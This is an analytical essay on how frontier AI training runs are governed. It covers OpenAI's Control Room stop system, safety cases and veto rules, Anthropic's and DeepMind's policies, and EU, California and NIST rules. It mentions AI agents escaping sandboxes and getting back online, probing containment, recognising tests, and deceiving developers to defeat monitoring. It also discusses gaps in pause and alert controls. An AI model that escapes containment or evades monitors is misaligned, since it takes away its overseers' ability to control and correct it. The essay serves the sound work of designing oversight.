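An if-then commitment is a stopping condition set in advance, and reviewers don't have to predict when the model will meet it. But it has no effect on a capability that nobody tests for. Learning from mistakes also does more harm when a model can reach other people's computers. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI treats reinforcement learning as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should do it only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with anyone else's systems. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it.

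### Dividing the work

No published work seems to argue for both strict control of infrastructure and full freedom for research. The closest is OpenAI's explanation of Control Room, the system it introduced in November 2026 for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI considers research code too scattered and changeable to contain critical safety protections, so it put the stop mechanism in the software that runs the models, which is more uniform.

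Each research job gets an ID. When the job requests output from a model, OpenAI's Control Room system checks whether the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request, whatever the researchers' own code does. It also blocks all requests if it breaks down. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model that monitors a training run can trigger a stop, and OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system.

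This arrangement is appealing because researchers make progress by trying things, and they would try fewer if every change needed approval. A limit built into the infrastructure also holds when an experiment goes wrong in a way nobody expected.

Strictly dividing operations from research doesn't work for a manual restart, which is an operation that carries out a research decision. A replay can confirm that faster code produces the same numbers, but matching numbers can't be the test for a new reward, which should change them. Under a strict division, the infrastructure team would confirm that the job had restarted properly and the researchers would be free to choose the reward, but nobody would be responsible for checking whether the new reward encouraged cheating.

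Reviewing every restart wouldn't solve this. Most restarts are harmless, and hot updates like those of Meituan's agents change a run without stopping it. It would be better to base the level of review on what changes:

- For a new machine, or new code that should give the same numbers, a replay is enough.
- If the change follows a rule fixed before the run, such as skipping a batch after a spike, the staff only need to log it.
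- A new reward, grader or data mixture needs a second reviewer who didn't propose it.
- Giving the model a new tool or wider network access should reopen the original approval.

OpenAI also limits researchers' freedom by requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting. This requirement closes the gap only if the safety case must be reviewed again after a large change to the job.

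### Giving outsiders a say

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants the law to block training or deployment if a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

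Others want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Amodei thinks stopping entirely is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

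The best argument for outside authority is that a company judges its own runs under commercial pressure. When two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring, executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

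Even so, OpenAI has not asked for an outside body that could refuse a run. It proposed international technical standards in September, but said they were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Altman and Brockman now propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with how well they can monitor the model. They don't say who would decide whether a developer had done so.

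They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. The K2-Horizon flagship ended its first phase with a loss of 0.88, or a perplexity of 2.4. Its perplexity was 3.0 at the start of the second phase because the text was different, though the model had hardly changed. A shared standard would therefore need a common set of test text and a correction for the different ways models divide text into tokens.

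Perplexity is well suited to approving runs in advance because developers can forecast loss better than any other result. They could often tell before a run whether the model would cross a threshold. But models with the same perplexity can have very different dangerous abilities, so Altman and Brockman are right to want other evaluations too.

So far, outsiders at OpenAI can mainly look and report. Under the agreements of 16 November, Apollo Research will publish two reports. thezvi reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. thezvi considers this valuable but well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

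Outsiders are also poorly placed to make emergency decisions. An inspector who has to read the logs and consult a lawyer can't stop a run within half an hour. Outsiders are better suited to approving runs beforehand, checking that the stop mechanism works, and investigating afterwards.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that call for a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run, IT之家 reports. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also call for dissent to be recorded in pre-mortems, in which people explain before the run how it might go wrong.

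During the run, a monitoring system looks for misaligned actions and alerts an on-call person. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The staff should keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express, and measure whether the model recognises that it is being tested. They should block the run if that measurement crosses a set threshold. After an incident, they should look for the root cause, write a postmortem and disclose what happened.

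These are serious controls, but someone could satisfy the new automatic pause rule by acknowledging an alert and then doing nothing. In September's escape, a person acknowledged the alert promptly, but the run continued for hours. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff should pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false. That rule covers this case but relies on people to act. It would be safer to combine the two rules so that a run stops automatically if nobody has resolved an alert after 30 minutes.

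Three vetoes also provide less protection than they seem to. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But they read the same safety case, and the people who want the run have probably written most of it. The reviewers also aren't fully independent of one another. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a July reorganisation in which the head of safety systems began reporting to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. The change may help safety staff influence a run early, which was OpenAI's stated aim, but it makes a veto harder to use. thezvi would also like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes.

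Recording dissent works only if people feel safe dissenting. Around the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it fired three safety researchers, who warned in an open letter that staff might become afraid to speak about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is correct, some employees may now hesitate to put an objection in writing.

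The guidelines also make the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This encourages them to take safety seriously, but it could also encourage them to play down incidents. Google's reliability engineers keep blame out of their postmortems to avoid this problem. OpenAI could reduce the risk by judging leaders on how quickly they report and contain problems, rather than on how few they report.

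thezvi argues that a model's attempt to break a rule should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Counting such attempts would follow the practice of high-reliability organisations, which learn from near misses. It would also have given OpenAI a record of its agents' probing in May and June.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or deployment. Leaving out pretraining is understandable, because a model in pretraining predicts text and doesn't act on anything. But K2-Horizon's flagship had strong scientific and mathematical abilities before any reinforcement learning, so under a rule like OpenAI's, it would have had them for some time before anyone had to write a safety case.

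### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's policy of 18 November fills part of this gap with safety reviews between stages. During research, when nobody yet knows how well a model behaves, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring as safeguards. Once employees use the model for practical work, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on the controls in the surrounding system.

The safety case and the monitoring have to be good enough for work within the research stage, such as the evaluation that led to July's attack. The reviews do make it harder for a model to come into wider use without anyone deciding that it should.

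The final authority remains inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. The advisory group can't block anything by itself, so the vetoes in the September guidelines are a real change. The OpenAI Foundation says the board committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. For the stage reviews, though, OpenAI says only that the advisory group may review a determination, so OpenAI can decide when to involve the group.

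### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic weakened its written rules about pausing in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

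Anthropic has recently been stricter than that policy requires. It postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if progress was insufficient. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to this work and plans to move more than 100 others. This is the clearest published example of a developer delaying pretraining, rather than reinforcement learning or a release, for safety reasons. But nothing seems to oblige Anthropic to do the same for the model after that.

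Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a frontier model before using the model in research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that he compares the wait to a control rod that keeps AI-driven research from accelerating out of control. The worry is reasonable, since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But Fermi's group knew what neutron count to expect each time it moved the rod. A waiting period needs something similar, such as a list of tests to finish and results that would extend the wait, or it will only delay the next step.

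Google DeepMind ties approval to what a model can do. When a model reaches an alert threshold, governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). The company's 2025 framework also requires a safety-case review before a large internal deployment of a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. Neither rule requires anyone to approve an ordinary training run before it starts. This saves effort on harmless runs, but a model can cross the threshold between two tests during a run that nobody reviewed.

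### What safety engineers object to

Safety cases come from older industries, and British nuclear power has used them since 1965. Some specialists think that AI developers have borrowed the name without most of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment. In such a case, they say, developers typically argue that the model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Engineers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but testing is only one step in the safety argument.

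A safety case covering an AI model's whole life would include decisions about which dangerous knowledge to keep out of the training data and whether to adopt a new design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. It would continue after release until the developer retired the model. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate pretraining safety case because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the others.

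This objection also applies to OpenAI's guidelines, which came out six months later and cover only one stage. A separate document is still practical, because a team about to start reinforcement learning can't redo the pretraining. But it should include what the developer knows about the earlier stages, such as what the pretraining data contained and how the model's parent checkpoints behaved. OpenAI's guidelines partly cover this by calling for an analysis of earlier runs.

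Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wants to do. They note that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They think a proper safety case would include gathering evidence about risks throughout development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it.

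Karnofsky would expect this sort of criticism, but he thinks it more useful to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the questions they list as open. That is a fair reply to complaints about notation or format, but not to the complaint that developers start too late, because a company can begin a rough safety case as easily before training as after it.

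To make a safety case, engineers list what could go wrong, assess each risk and show how they control it. The harder problem is that this list will be incomplete for a model whose abilities nobody can fully predict. thezvi says he still worries about relying on such lists, and doubts that even full compliance with the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

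A developer can partly avoid the problem by arguing from what the model can reach instead of what it can do. If a sandbox has no connection to the internet, the developer needn't list everything the model might do there. This is probably the most useful kind of safety case for training today, and it fits OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access. But this argument also depends on the model's abilities, because a model that is better at hacking can find more ways out. OpenAI's agents found several before training resumed in October. Containment also doesn't cover what the model learns, which matters once the model leaves the sandbox.

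To deal with the remaining uncertainty, a safety case could include forecasts of dangerous-capability scores and the rate of rule-breaking, and commit staff to stopping the run if the results fall well outside those forecasts.

### What binds, and when

The existing laws mainly require developers to describe and report risks. None of those discussed here requires a developer to get permission before training.

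The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOPs of training computation, unless some other measure already classifies it as posing systemic risk. For a planned frontier run, that can mean notifying before training starts. The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet their legal duties. Signatories write a safety framework, run lighter evaluations at set points during development and protect the model's weights. Before putting the model on the market, they complete a full risk assessment and a model report. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if later training changes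 what a model can do.

The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code agree to consider the whole life of a model they intend to sell, but a research model that the company never means to release, like the one behind July's attack, may fall outside these duties.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework Compliance Era* explains that the law has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and that its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state summaries of those risks, normally every three months.

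Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring counts as such an incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore argue that many breakouts during training don't qualify.

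SB 53 lets each company write the framework that it then has to follow, so the law's effect depends heavily on what companies commit to. New laws increasingly rely on such frameworks, which is partly why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May. The company applies the document's assessment process to internal use only in some cases, and only to the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

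The thresholds also leave out some large runs. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per active weight per token. By that estimate, pretraining the K2-Horizon flagship took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOPs (6 × 24 billion active weights × 15.1 trillion tokens), which is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of California's.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices apply when AI agents undermine their operators' rules or safeguards without being instructed to. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying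 the government.

This operational practice is adapted from guidance on ordinary cybersecurity incidents. It would have helped in July, when agents got back online soon after OpenAI repaired its server. A developer that applies the practice to containment should test the containment against the same model that escaped.

| Rule | Before a run | During training and internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
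| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notification if the developer knows the model will cross the threshold | Lighter evaluations, protection of weights | Full risk assessment and model report |
| California's SB 53 | No approval, but a large developer needs a published framework | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Published report on the model |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Preparation for incidents | Detection, response, recovery, reporting | Nothing |
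| OpenAI's guidelines (voluntary) | Safety case and vetoes, for reinforcement learning | Monitoring and automatic pause | Nothing |
| OpenAI's stage reviews (voluntary) | Nothing | Review before internal use | Review before external use |
| Google DeepMind's framework (voluntary) | Nothing | Approved response plan at an alert threshold | Safety-case review if the model has reached a threshold |
| Amodei's proposal (not law) | Risk assessment, possible block on training | Embedded evaluators, waiting period | Mandatory tests, possible block on deployment |

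Of the controls in the table, only OpenAI's vetoes and Amodei's proposal can stop a run before it starts. OpenAI can abolish the vetoes, and no legislature has passed the proposal.
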